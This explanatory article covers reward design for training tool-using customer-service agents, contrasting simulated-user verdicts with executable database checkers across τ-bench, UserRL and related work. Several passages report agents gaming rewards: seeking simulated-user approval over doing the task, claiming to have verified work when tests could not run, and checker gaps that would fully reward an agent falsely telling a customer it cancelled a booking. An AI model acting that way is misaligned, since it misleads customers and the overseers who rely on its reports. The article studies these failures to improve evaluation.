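# Executable Checkers in Place of Simulated-User Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Using Dialogue Agents

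## Tool-using dialogue agents and the simulated user's three jobs

A tool-using dialogue agent is a language model that talks with a customer and, between messages, calls software functions, or tools, that read or change a company's records, such as by looking up or canceling an order. In customer service, the usual setting, someone might want to move a flight or exchange a purchase. The agent has to find out exactly what they want, check that the company's rules allow it, and make the change in the database.

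Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent holds thousands of practice conversations, each conversation receives a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring ones more likely. Human customers are too slow and expensive for this, so a second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. The simulated user can also supply the score by judging how the conversation went. Alternatively, the score can come from a checker, a small program written for one task that inspects the database after the conversation and returns pass or fail.

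### One exchange in a delivered order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation that includes most of what a tool-using dialogue agent has to do. GPT-4 plays the customer, Mei Kovacs, from a short instruction that the agent cannot see. She wants to exchange a water bottle for a bigger one and a desk lamp for a dimmer one. She would prefer the new lamp to use an AC adapter, then a battery, then USB. If the agent asks for confirmation, she exchanges only the lamp.

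The agent, GPT-4o, starts with none of this information. It asks for an email address, and the simulated user gives one that does not exist. The agent then uses her name and zip code instead, which the rules permit. It opens her profile, finds three orders and asks her for the order number. She cannot remember it, so the agent looks up the first order, which contains both items and has the status "delivered". It asks what she would like instead and reads the catalogue. The lamp comes in twelve versions. Hers is white, has medium brightness and runs on USB power. Three versions have low brightness, and all three are in stock. Given her preferences, the only right answer is the one of these three that runs on an AC adapter, a silver lamp at $143.02.

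But the agent offers her two lamps, the silver one and a black one that costs $135.24. The black lamp has medium brightness, so it is no dimmer than the one she owns. The simulated user picks the black lamp. The agent warns her that the order allows only one exchange, lists the details, gets a yes and calls the exchange tool. The database now holds an exchange request for the wrong lamp and a price difference of $2.70 in her favour. The simulated user ends the conversation, and the task counts as failed.

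The business rules, a page or two of text in the agent's prompt, govern all of this. The agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. It may exchange items only in a delivered order, only for another version of the same product, and only after listing the details and getting an explicit yes. Some of these rules are also in the code of the exchange tool, which rejects an undelivered order, an out-of-stock item, or a gift card with too little balance. Others exist only as text, so the tool would record the exchange even if the customer had never said yes. The tool also doesn't compare the brightness of the two lamps, so it would accept either the black one or the silver one.

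The agent therefore has to ask questions, but language models do not do so reliably. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reviews an earlier test, *Noisy-ToolBench*, which showed that models tend to invent missing details that a tool needs.

The difficulty comes from how the task splits up the information:

| | Agent | Simulated user | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's private instruction | no | yes | no |
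| Business rules | yes | no | no |
| Messages between the two | yes | yes | the agent's messages only |
| Tool calls and their results | yes | no | no |
| Database | only through tools | no | yes, at the end |
| Target state | no | no | yes |

The target state is what the database should contain when the conversation ends, here an exchange request for the silver lamp with the difference charged to PayPal. The final state is what it actually contains. As the simulated user's column shows, the simulated user can't check whether an exchange has gone through when the agent says it has. Developers keep the same limits on what each side can see when they train on these tasks. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated user produces several fields at each turn, including a label for its conversational strategy, but the agent receives only the spoken line. The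 simulated user never sees tool names, arguments or raw results.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

The lamp exchange is one of 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The retail database has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second domain, airline, has 50 tasks on flight bookings. Each task consists of a private instruction for the simulated user and a list of the database writes that a correct agent would make. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the state those writes would produce.

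Such a comparison makes sense only if each instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't mention a payment method, the simulated user might name PayPal in one run and a credit card in the next, and two equally good conversations would leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed any ambiguity they found, and ran it again. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that almost never succeeded.

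The airline domain depends more on the business rules than the retail domain does. Deleting the rules from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its success rate on retail only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense about returns and exchanges was enough for most of its successes. On airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership tier and cabin class, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom domain in *τ²-Bench* where the customer also has tools, an arrangement they call dual control. As in phone support, the agent can change the account, but only the customer can restart the handset. The simulated user therefore gets a mock phone with 15 functions that read its condition and 15 that change it.

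In one of their tasks, a customer named John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. Before the conversation starts, two setup functions turn on airplane mode and unseat the SIM card. The agent looks up the account and asks him to check the phone's status. The simulated user calls the status function and reports that airplane mode is on. The agent asks him to turn it off, and he does, but he still has no signal. After a further check, the agent suggests reseating the SIM card, which restores full signal. The scoring program then tests only whether the phone's service status is "connected".

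The researchers built these tasks from parts, each with functions that create a fault, functions that repair it, and assertions that must hold afterwards. Software combines the parts into 2,285 tasks and confirms for each task that the full repair satisfies the assertions and no partial repair does. The benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114 tasks.

The simulated user is instructed to reveal information gradually and invent nothing. It may call a phone function only when the agent requests it, one action at a time, and must report what the function returned. When it considers the goal met, it writes a stop marker to end the conversation. Other markers signal a transfer to a human agent or a situation for which its instructions give no guidance.

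Dual control made the tasks much harder for the models of the time. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues then removed the simulated user and gave the agent all the tools, including the phone's. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A good part of the failures therefore came from having to guide another party through the repair, but many still came from the diagnosis itself.

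Models have since passed those scores. *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at 98% on telecom, and in spring 2026 Sierra put the best text models at about 85% on τ-bench tasks. In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which extends the benchmark family to voice calls and large collections of company documents. Researchers still test agents on the retail, airline and telecom domains and model training tasks on them.

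### Counting only repeated success

An average success rate hides something that matters a great deal to a company with a million customers, namely whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for this (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task has had n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

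$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. Take a task with three successes in four attempts. Its pass^1 is 3/4, the ordinary success rate. Six pairs of attempts exist and three of them are free of the failed one, so pass^2 is 1/2. And pass^4 is zero. The better-known measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt afterwards, but a customer on the phone gets one attempt.

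GPT-4o's pass^1 on retail was about 61%, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. The much higher pass^8 implies that GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly always, others hardly ever, and the rest only some of the time. Later models show a similar but smaller decline. In the table that Gao and colleagues compiled, GPT-5's score on airline falls from 62.5% at pass^1 to 48.0% at pass^4.

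### From example conversations to rollouts

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method used in most of this work, describes SFT and reinforcement learning as two versions of one procedure. Both adjust the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in some text, by an amount that depends on a weight. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative. SFT can therefore show an agent good conversations, but it doesn't train on the mistakes the agent makes in its own conversations.

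SFT alone can still improve an agent substantially. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, an open-weight model, on synthetic conversations, which raised its telecom pass^1 from 28.5% to 85.4% before any reinforcement learning. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* also starts with SFT, using 1,580 annotated conversations.

The next stage uses rollouts, which are complete practice conversations with all their tool calls. In each rollout, the database starts in the task's initial state, the agent and the simulated user take turns until one of them ends the conversation or it reaches a length limit, and the rollout receives its reward. Gao and colleagues used up to 512 rollouts per batch in their airline experiments, and one training run contains many batches. A person could not play the user in all those conversations, but a language model can do so cheaply. In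 the τ²-bench experiments, a conversation between two copies of GPT-4.1 cost Barres and colleagues about 15 cents.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, turns rewards into weights by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

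Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids training that network. The original work used rewards from a trained scoring model, but the formula works with rewards from any source. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the case relevant here, in which a verifier returns 1 or 0.

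Suppose the agent attempts the lamp task four times. In rollout A it exchanges the lamp for the silver one, which is correct. In B it orders the black lamp. In C it exchanges the water bottle as well, and in D it gives up and transfers the customer to a human colleague. Accurate scoring gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Rollout A's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the advantage of each of the others is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

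Training then raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in rollout A, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the others, with weight 0.58. The opening question about the email address gets the same weight as the tool call that decided the outcome. Clipping limits the size of each update so that one batch doesn't change the model too abruptly. When a separate model plays the user, its tokens are left out of the update. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommendation agent with GRPO, explicitly counts only the agent's tokens.

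After dividing by the standard deviation, a lone success among failures has a larger advantage than a success in a group with two successes and two failures, where the advantages are +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect of the division as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Because the method compares rollouts with one another, a wrong score for one also affects the others. Suppose the scorer passes rollout B by mistake. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces the black lamp as strongly as the silver one. The correct rollout's advantage falls by over 40%, and training discourages rollouts C and D, which the scorer judged correctly, almost twice as strongly as before.

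### Three jobs, and which of them a checker replaces

A simulated user in such a system can do up to three separate jobs, and treating them as one causes much of the confusion about reward noise.

The simulated user produces the conversation, and the agent learns what the customer wants only from the simulated user's messages. τ-bench deliberately samples these messages with randomness, so the same instruction leads to different wording and a different order of details each time.

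The simulated user also acts on the shared state and decides when to stop. In telecom, it flips switches on a phone whose condition the scoring program later checks. In retail, it has no tools, but the agent can't change the database without its consent, so giving consent has nearly the same effect. Its decision to stop matters just as much because it determines which state is final. If it ends the conversation one turn too early, the final database will lack the exchange the agent was about to make. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters plays the user and also generates the tool results. As the user, it ends a task by returning an empty reply once it judges that no further interaction is necessary.

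The remaining job is scoring. A developer can ask the simulated user whether its request was met, or for a satisfaction rating, and train the agent on the answer. This is a verdict reward, meaning one that depends on the simulated user's own judgement of the conversation. It is convenient because the model is already running and has the private instruction. But the simulated user can talk, act and stop without supplying the reward, and several training systems keep scoring separate. In *SimRec*, the simulated user responds in words to each recommended item but is not told which items count as correct, and the environment separately checks whether the item belongs to the acceptable set. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated user on human conversations with a reward of its own, then freezes it, uses it as part of the agent's environment, and defines the agent's task reward separately.

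A checker replaces only the simulated user's scoring. The simulated user still talks to the agent, consents or flips the switches, and decides when the conversation ends.

The lamp exchange shows that the simulated user can still affect the reward when a checker assigns it. The simulated user accepted the black lamp, thanked the agent and ended the conversation, and it might well have given a good rating if asked. A comparison with the target state correctly gives zero, because the database holds the wrong lamp. Yao and colleagues classify the case as an agent error, since the agent failed to work out which lamp met the request. Elsewhere in the same paper, they cite it as a limitation of the simulated user, which authorised a lamp without checking its features. Both descriptions fit. The agent should not have offered a medium-brightness lamp to someone who wanted a dimmer one. But it had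 also listed the silver lamp and its brightness, and if the simulated user had followed its instruction and chosen that one, the same list of options would have led to a reward of 1.

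## Rewards taken from the simulated user's verdict

Researchers were training dialogue systems against simulated users in the 1990s, long before language models could play that role. They determined success with a rule the designer had set in advance, rather than by asking the simulated user.

### Fixed rules in earlier dialogue research

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explain why researchers began using simulated users. A spoken flight-booking system must decide at every turn whether to ask, confirm or look something up, and there were too few recorded conversations to learn this from. One group worked with about 10^87 possible dialogue states, while a typical collection held around a thousand annotated dialogues. Researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the user to the recordings and let the system practise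 against it. The first such model, from 1997, chose each reply based only on the system's last utterance, so a simulated traveller could ask to fly from New York to New York. Later models gave the traveller a fixed goal.

The system in this work received a small penalty for each action and a large reward for completing the task, such as booking a flight.

*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) described what was effectively a checker for movie-ticket booking, before language models were used to simulate users. Each simulated user's goal consisted of constraints, such as the film, theatre and start time, and questions the user wanted answered. When the agent announced that it was ready to book, the simulator compared the tickets with the constraints. The conversation succeeded only if the tickets matched and the agent had answered every question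 within the turn limit.

The rule had a flaw that designers of checkers still have to guard against. If no film in the database met the constraints and the agent correctly said so, the rule recorded a failure because the agent had booked no ticket. Li and colleagues chose this knowingly and argued that it hardly affects comparisons between algorithms, but an agent in training would still lose reward for correctly reporting that no film matched.

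They also warned early on that agents can easily find the errors in a simulator learned from data and turn false dialogues into a "success", which makes the measured quality misleadingly high. Trials with people could have exposed this, but Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues noted in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely ran them.

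### UserRL: eight environments with different scorers

Language models made it possible to simulate users who are vague, emotional or hard to convince. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how rewards changed with these users, from a single task-success signal to dedicated reward models for each new layer of user behaviour.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight practice environments, which they call gyms. In each one the agent can use some or all of three moves: talk to the user, search, or submit an answer. Software awards points turn by turn. Qian and colleagues describe task completion as "strictly rule-based", and fixed formulas do convert events into points. But in six of the eight gyms, a language model first decides what happened:

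| Gym | Agent's task | What a language model decides | What a rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuadeGym | change the user's mind about a claim | the user's new stance | steps moved, divided by six |
| TurtleGym | explain the hidden twist in a story | how well the explanation meets each criterion | the weighted total, and whether it beats the best earlier answer |
| TravelGym | learn preferences and recommend bookings | whether a question concerns a relevant preference | whether the chosen option is the best one or an acceptable one |
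| FunctionGym | discover a hidden arithmetic rule | nothing | whether the final number is right |
| TauGym | τ-bench's customer-service tasks | nothing in the scoring | τ-bench's own evaluation |
| IntentionGym (test only) | ask about details missing from a request | which details a question covers | points by importance of the detail |
| TelepathyGym (test only) | guess what the user is thinking of | whether the guess is right | 1 or 0 |
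| SearchGym (test only) | answer a question by web search | whether the answer matches the reference (default setting) | 1 or 0 |

PersuadeGym rewards the agent only for changing the simulated user's stance. The user starts at "Strongly Agree" on a controversial statement, and the agent sends an argument. A single call to the language model then produces the user's private reasoning, spoken reply and new stance on a seven-point scale. A move from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral" is three steps and earns 0.5. An invented statistic therefore earns as much as a true one if it moves the user equally far.

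IntentionGym uses separate language model calls to simulate the user and to score the agent. The first call writes the user's reply without access to the list of missing details. The second takes no part in the conversation and compares the agent's question with that list to decide which details it covered.

For training, Qian and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. They then ran a variant of GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. Their best setting discounts later points:

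$$R = \sum_{j} 0.8^{\,j-1}\, r_j$$

where r_j is the number of points earned on turn j. A point on the first turn counts in full and a point on the fifth counts 0.41, so the agent learns to make progress early. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57 over the eight gyms, against 0.51 when the points were simply added up. GPT-4o averaged 0.44.

The gains varied a lot between gyms. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.14 to 0.51 in TravelGym and from 0.04 to 0.20 in TauGym, but only from 0.40 to 0.46 in PersuadeGym. Another reward setting reached 0.58 in PersuadeGym, and the test set has only 42 persuasion tasks, so the small gain there is weak evidence against verdict rewards. The agent trained on all five training gyms together, so it is impossible to isolate the verdict reward's contribution.

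Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with people in two gyms, TurtleGym and TelepathyGym. The agents scored higher with people, mainly because people volunteered hints where the simulated user answered only yes, no or maybe. The tasks in both gyms have a right answer. No one has tested whether an agent trained in PersuadeGym could persuade a person.

*Not Every User Says It All* later tested how UserRL distributes credit, separately from who awards it. The tasks were scored by success or failure, and the simulated users' replies lost up to 40% of their sentences during training. On ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel and train bookings, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 69.2% of tasks when the user's replies were left intact. An agent trained with plain GRPO solved 85.9%, although it started from a different checkpoint.

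### Paying for good questions and respected preferences

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulated user's judgement more selectively. The agents do research on the web or find which functions in a software project need changing. A language model first removes the details from each request, which shortens the average software task from 194 words to 11. The simulated user has the full version, and the agent can ask the user questions through a tool. Each simulated user also has a preference about how the agent should ask, such as one question at a time or only multiple-choice questions.

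The reward is a sum of three parts.

The first part measures the work itself. In the software task, a rule compares the agent's list of functions with the correct list and computes an F1 score, which falls if the agent omits correct functions or includes wrong ones.

The second part depends on how the simulated user classifies the effort each question demands. A question is low-effort if the full request already contains the answer, medium-effort if the user has to think and then reply "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to investigate. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

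The third part covers the preference, with a bonus of 0.05 for full compliance and a penalty for violations. Of the 20 preferences, four can be checked just by counting the questions or looking at their position, and two impose no requirement. For the other 14, the simulated user acts as a model judge with a written criterion. Some of these would not need a model, since a line of code could check, for example, that questions contain no commas.

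Although the bonuses are small, a single classification by the simulated user can change the reward more than most differences in the quality of the work. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on the task, asks two questions and respects the preference. If the simulated user rates both questions as low-effort, the total is 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90. If it rates one of them as high-effort, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35.

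Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with the full reward and with parts of it removed. These are the results on the software task, with vague requests:

| Training reward | Task score (F1, %) | Sessions with low user effort (%) | Preference respected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
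| task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| all three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone raised the agent's task score but made it worse at respecting preferences. With the full reward, the agent scored almost as well on the task and behaved much better. However, the last two columns depend largely on the same kind of judgement that the agent was trained on, so some improvement there is unsurprising.

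The user study is stronger evidence. Thirty-three people with programming experience worked through 100 software tasks with each of three agents and rated the agents. The trained agent scored 3.75 overall, its untrained version 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. The trained agent resolved 71% of the tasks and the untrained version 70%, so the trained agent's higher rating probably came from how it dealt with people.

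### Where verdicts go wrong

The scorer can be inconsistent, because a language model that samples its output can score the same conversation differently on two occasions. GRPO then trains on these random differences. Suppose four rollouts are equally good and the scorer passes each with 80% probability. All four will receive the same verdict in only 41% of groups. In a group with three passes and one failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only bad one. Random errors of this kind mostly slow training down, since over many groups they affect good and bad behaviour alike. Qian and colleagues limit them by running the scoring calls at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most probable output.

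Different models can still give different verdicts under that setting. Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with five simulated users. The task score stayed between 54.7% and 58.1%, but the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 74.9% with GPT-4o to 89.5% with GPT-5. The conversations also differed, so this range is an upper estimate of the disagreement between scorers. Having each model score the same transcript would isolate that disagreement.

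Leniency does little harm if it raises every rating equally. When a simulated user adds two points to every rating, the group's average also rises by two points, so the advantages stay the same. But if the simulated user gives pass/fail verdicts and passes every conversation, there are no differences in reward to learn from. And leniency towards one kind of failure, such as a polite conversation that ends with the wrong lamp, reinforces that failure.

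Sun and colleagues found some evidence of a systematic error. The trained agent asked very few high-effort questions during simulated training, but in the user study it asked more of them than either of the other agents. They attribute this partly to the simulated user estimating effort differently from a person. The agent also asked questions in 98% of sessions, against 35% for the others, so it had more chances to ask a high-effort one. A more direct test of leniency compared models' ratings with those of 451 people, and it belongs with the evidence on human feedback.

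The simulated user cannot see the database, so it has to judge the agent by the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. Participants in the user study complained that the untrained agent sometimes declared an issue resolved without proper verification, and that the trained agent claimed to have verified its work when the tests could not run. Unlike a simulated retail customer, these participants could inspect the agent's code and compare it with a correct solution.

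The most serious criticism of these rewards is that agents learn to win approval instead of doing the task. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated users tend to accept wrong work and give away the answer too early, and that agents exploit this. Their experiments, though, base the reward on a reference answer rather than the simulated user's verdict. In a document-editing task, the reward is the BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording between the agent's final text and a reference text. In a mathematics task, a model judge compares the final answer with the correct one.

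Before training, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 32.2 on editing. Training against an ordinary prompted simulator lowered this to 26.1, while training against a calibrated simulator raised it to 34.6. In mathematics both simulators helped, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and 91.5% with the calibrated one. The fall in editing shows that mistakes in a simulated user's turns can make an agent worse even when something else supplies the score. It can't show that the agent learned to seek a favourable verdict from the user, because the agent wasn't rewarded for one.

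The calibrated simulator imitates user turns from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, though Wang and colleagues present the calibration as alignment with human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final evaluation, so the calibrated simulator may have helped because it resembled the test user, whether or not it resembled people.

Their paper also contains a theorem on how far performance in simulation can stray from performance with real users. Let δ_i measure how much the simulated user's reply at turn i differs in distribution from a real user's, let H be the number of turns and R_max the largest possible reward per turn. Then

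$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where J is the expected total reward. An early discrepancy counts more because it affects every later turn. With seven turns and the same δ at each, the bound is 28δ, and it grows with the square of the conversation's length. That holds if every turn can earn a reward. If the only reward comes at the end, as in their own experiments, the same proof gives 7δ and the growth is linear. In either case the theorem assumes one reward function for both worlds. It covers a simulated user that talks differently from people, and leaves out one that also judges differently.

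So the claim that agents learn to please a simulated user rests here on Li and colleagues' warning and Wang and colleagues' argument. It is plausible, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would train an agent on the simulated user's verdict and score the same conversations with a database check kept out of the reward. The claim would be proved if the verdicts improved and the database results did not.

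### What a verdict can reach

A comparison of database states gives the same score to an agent that asks one well-chosen question and an agent that annoys the customer with ten, if both make the right exchange. It also does not measure whether the agent followed the customer's preference for short questions. In persuasion tasks, there may be no database entry to compare. Goals like these are the main reason to accept the simulated user's verdict as a reward despite its faults.

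In Sun and colleagues' experiments, agents did worse on such goals when the reward left them out. One simulated user requires every question to be in JSON, a structured data format. Without the preference reward, the agent's compliance fell from about 100% to about 30% during training. Without the effort reward, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, in effect handing its own work to the user. Rewarding correct final answers does not discourage this and may encourage it, because the simulated user has information that helps with the task.

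With the full reward, the agent learned to tell when a question was needed. The share of sessions in which it asked anything rose from 50% to 100% for vague software requests and stayed low for precise ones. The penalties were essential. In preliminary runs without any bonus or penalty for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. With both, it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good.

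The form of the judgement probably matters too. Sun and colleagues ask the simulated user whether the full request contains the answer to a particular question, rather than whether the user is satisfied. This leaves less room for politeness and gives the model a text to check against. A separate task score measures whether the work is correct. In the lamp exchange, a database check would determine whether Mei Kovacs got the right lamp, and a model would judge only whether the agent had asked her for an order number that it could look up itself.

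## How a check of the final state becomes a reward

The checker compares the final state with the target state and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Developers still have to decide which differences count and whether a state that almost matches should get partial reward.

### From the starting database to a score

For the lamp exchange, the software first loads a database in which Mei Kovacs's order has the status "delivered". Every rollout needs a fresh copy, because if rollouts shared one database, the second would begin with an order that the first had already exchanged. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks, stores the starting state as a SQLite database file and loads it into an isolated engine for each conversation.

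The agent and the simulated user then talk, and the agent's tool calls change the copy. The tools are ordinary code, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. In LOGIGEN, the conversation ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker, when it has strayed too far from the task to recover, or after 50 turns. The software then saves the database's final state as a snapshot.

Even the snapshot can come from the wrong database. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps for testing agents, where evaluation code that runs in the same process can redirect later queries to a different database. The study keeps the original connections open so that it inspects the database the agent changed.

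The next step is to normalise the snapshot by removing differences that have no meaning. For example, the rows of a table have no natural order, so two databases with the same contents may list them differently. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* sorts the rows of each table and then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the contents are the same. Two runs may also end with identical rows but different change logs, perhaps because one made a redundant update.

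Automatic IDs and timestamps need similar treatment. If the shop's software stamps every exchange request with the current time, no rollout will match a target recorded last week. Zeng and colleagues leave these fields out of the comparison.

The target state is the starting database with the task's list of correct writes applied. Here the list is a single call that exchanges the old lamp for the silver one. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a training method for agents that call tools over several turns, compares the final and target states either by their hashes or value by value. Comparing hashes is quick but shows only whether the states differ, so a developer needs the full contents to find which row is wrong.

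The comparison then returns 1 or 0. Four rollouts that all end with the silver lamp always get the same score, whereas a simulated user could score them differently because its verdicts are sampled.

The conversation affects the score only through the database it produces. The agent would have received the same reward if Mei Kovacs's email address had worked, or if it had opened her three orders in a different sequence, because lookups don't change any data. Writes to unrelated records usually give the same result in either order too. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had a reference sequence of tool calls for each training task, but compared final states instead of calls because several sequences can solve the same task.

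### The state must be right and the customer informed

Some of what a customer wants never enters the database. τ-bench therefore multiplies two scores, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires.

One τ-bench customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The business rules permit only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her private instruction is to choose whichever option saves more money and to find out how much each would save. The correct outcome is one database write, a return of the water bottle with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must also include "54.04", the price of the bottle, and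 "41.64", the saving from the exchange. If the agent returns the bottle but mentions only the refund, the reward is 1 × 0 = 0.

The test for information searches for those exact characters, so an agent fails if it rounds the refund to "about $54" but passes if it quotes both amounts and swaps them.

Two groups that trained agents on these tasks dropped the second factor. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, found it too sensitive to phrasing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, observed that it made it harder for the agent to learn correct tool use. Multiplying the factors makes this likely, because an agent that makes the right return but words the refund differently gets the same zero as one that returns the wrong item, so training discourages its correct tool call along with its wording. But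 without the second factor, an agent can earn full reward without telling Mei Davis what she would save.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, even under the complete rule, a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The agent could issue the return without first getting the explicit yes that the business rules require and still receive a reward of 1.

Barres and colleagues kept both checks in τ²-bench and added three more. A status assertion tests one condition in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A natural-language assertion describes something that should be true of the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Action matching requires every call in the reference solution to appear among the calls the agent and the user made. Each task uses whichever of the five checks suit it.

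The telecom tasks use only status assertions, which are more permissive than a comparison of whole databases. John Smith's task would pass even if the agent also had him change an unrelated setting. The assertion reads the simulated user's database as well as the agent's. A check limited to the agent's tool calls would miss the repair, because John Smith carries it out himself.

An agent's reward can depend heavily on which checks a task uses. In an airline task from EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, part of the manual for a model-testing toolkit, Emma Kim wants to cancel a reservation, possibly more than 24 hours after booking it, and the agent should refuse. The list of correct writes is empty, so the target state is the same as the starting state. The task record includes the assertion that the agent should refuse, but the reward is based only on the database and a list of required information,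 which is also empty. An agent that told Emma Kim it had canceled her reservation, but never called the tool, would therefore receive full reward.

### Four ways to compare

The strictest design is to compare everything. Cai and colleagues represent the state of an environment as a list of attributes with their values, such as a project ID with the value P0001. With S* for the target state and Ŝ for the state after the rollout, their reward is

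$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{S} = S^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single wrong value anywhere gives zero. This protects the customer's other records, but a harmless difference costs as much as a serious one.

Zeng and colleagues compare the databases row by row after removing the automatic IDs and timestamps:

$$\text{DIFF}(s_a, s_b) = \sum_{T} \big|\, \text{rows}(T, s_a) \;\triangle\; \text{rows}(T, s_b) \,\big|$$

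Here T runs over the tables, and the triangle stands for the symmetric difference, the rows that appear in only one version of a table. The final reward is 1 if DIFF is zero and 0 otherwise. A row the agent failed to add or added by mistake counts as one difference. A row with a wrong value counts as two, because the wrong version is only in the final state and the right version is only in the target.

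Read literally, the formula can miss duplicate actions, because a set contains each element only once. If an agent issues the same refund twice, the two new rows may differ only in their IDs and timestamps. Once those fields are removed, the rows are identical and count as one, so the double refund would pass. A program that counts repeated rows would catch it.

Comparing the whole database matters because agents often do what the customer asked but also do something the customer didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that evaluators often count such a run as a success. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), where agents work with students' learning records, an untrained agent passed a check of its written content in 169 of 180 trials but left the records in the correct state in only 92. It caused an unwanted side effect in 84 trials and missed a required change in 63.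 A reward based on the text alone would have treated nearly all 180 trials as equally good.

A program can also examine the agent's writes instead of the data they produced. Tan and colleagues collect the tool calls that successfully changed the database and give a reward of 1 if their arguments completely match the annotated ones. A call that the shop's software rejects, for example because the gift card's balance is too low, doesn't count against the agent. *RC-GRPO* compares the final states and also requires every reference call to have a match among the agent's calls, in any order. The second test ignores extra calls, so the state comparison has to catch those.

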